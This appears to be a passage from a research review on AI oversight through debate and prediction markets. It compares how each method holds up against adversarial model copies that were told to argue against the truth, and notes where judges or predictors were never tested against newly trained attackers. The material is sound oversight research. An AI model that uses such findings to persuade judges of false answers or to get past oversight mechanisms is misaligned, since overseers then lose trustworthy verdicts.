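Because these speakers trained against the judge, the experiment gives better evidence about resistance to persuasion than the earlier ones did. But it tested the judge only against speakers who were already in training. The researchers paired each version of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training, and saw no clear sign that the two were cycling through the same strategies. They did not train a new Bob from scratch against the finished Alice and the same judge.

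### A market and a debate with nine adversaries

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) compared a prediction market with a debate among ten agents, some of which were instructed to work against the truth. All ten were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and they answered TruthfulQA questions that each had one right and one wrong answer.

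In the debate, each agent gave an answer with reasons, read what the others had written, and answered again. In the market, the agents saw the question, the two answers and the current prices, and could buy shares in either answer, but they exchanged no arguments. A share in the right answer paid $1.

The market set its prices with the logarithmic market scoring rule. If agents have bought q₁ shares in the first answer and q₂ in the second, the rule gives a total cost of

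C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

where b was 100. An agent pays the amount by which its purchase raises C. The price of the first answer is

p₁ = e^(q₁/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

Both prices are 0.50 when no shares have been sold. Suppose an agent with $100 is 90 per cent confident in the first answer. Under the experiment's trading rule, the agent spends a fraction of its money equal to its confidence minus the price, which is 0.40, or $40. That buys about 68.5 shares and raises the price to about 0.66. The agent makes $28.50 if the answer is right and loses $40 if it is wrong.

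An agent that moves the price of an answer from p to p′ gains b ln(p′/p) if the answer is right and b ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is wrong. This gain is b times the reduction in the market's log loss. An agent therefore maximises its expected profit by moving the price to the probability it believes. The experiment's simpler trading rule did not move the price all the way to that probability.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each method got right.

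| Honest agents | Adversaries | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2 | 67.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6 | 44.0 |

Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, but with nine adversaries it did worse than guessing. The market was more robust, although an agent working alone scored 70.2 per cent, higher than the market in any row.

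This experiment and Hubinger's game both use a market and log loss, but his predictor forecasts what a judge will conclude after reading arguments, while this market has no judge or arguments and pays agents according to an answer key. An adversary in this market therefore loses money when it moves the price away from the right answer, whereas Hubinger's adversary is rewarded for moving the forecast in either direction. Agents also kept their winnings and losses over 50 questions, so those that were often wrong had less and less to bet with, but developers can use this protection only if they already know the answers.

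The debate also differs from the one that Irving and colleagues proposed. It had no separate judge, and one honest agent could face nine opponents instead of one. The result shows that a group of models can reach wrong answers through debate when most of its members argue for them, but it is weak evidence about how a judge would decide after hearing one speaker on each side.

Begin and colleagues also tried adversaries that skipped a bet whenever the right answer's price was above 0.65. With nine adversaries, this raised the market's accuracy from 58.4 to 75.2 per cent. The researchers imposed this rule themselves, although they describe the adversaries as deterring themselves. The rule relied on knowing the right answer and removed 44 per cent of the adversaries' bets, so the result mainly shows that the market works better when adversaries trade less.

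In the same study, the errors of two honest copies of the model had a correlation of about 0.70. By a standard formula, ten such copies are equivalent to only 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding copies of the same model to a game may therefore uncover few arguments that the first copy missed.

All of these figures measure accuracy. The adversaries followed instructions and did not learn from the other agents' reactions, so the experiment did not test either method against opponents trained to defeat it.

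### A predictor under a new attack

None of these experiments trained a predictor of human verdicts against an adversary and then attacked it with a new adversary. Gho and colleagues implemented market making by prompting models, without training them. Kirchner and colleagues did train new provers against verifiers whose training was complete, but those verifiers had learned from an answer key instead of people's verdicts. The judge in Kenton's experiment never learned from the attacks on it.

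The human studies recorded real verdicts, often before and after an argument, and such a predictor would need this kind of data. But each of Hackenburg's participants heard only one side of the question, and nobody had trained the speakers in the debate experiments to change a forecast of the judges' verdicts.
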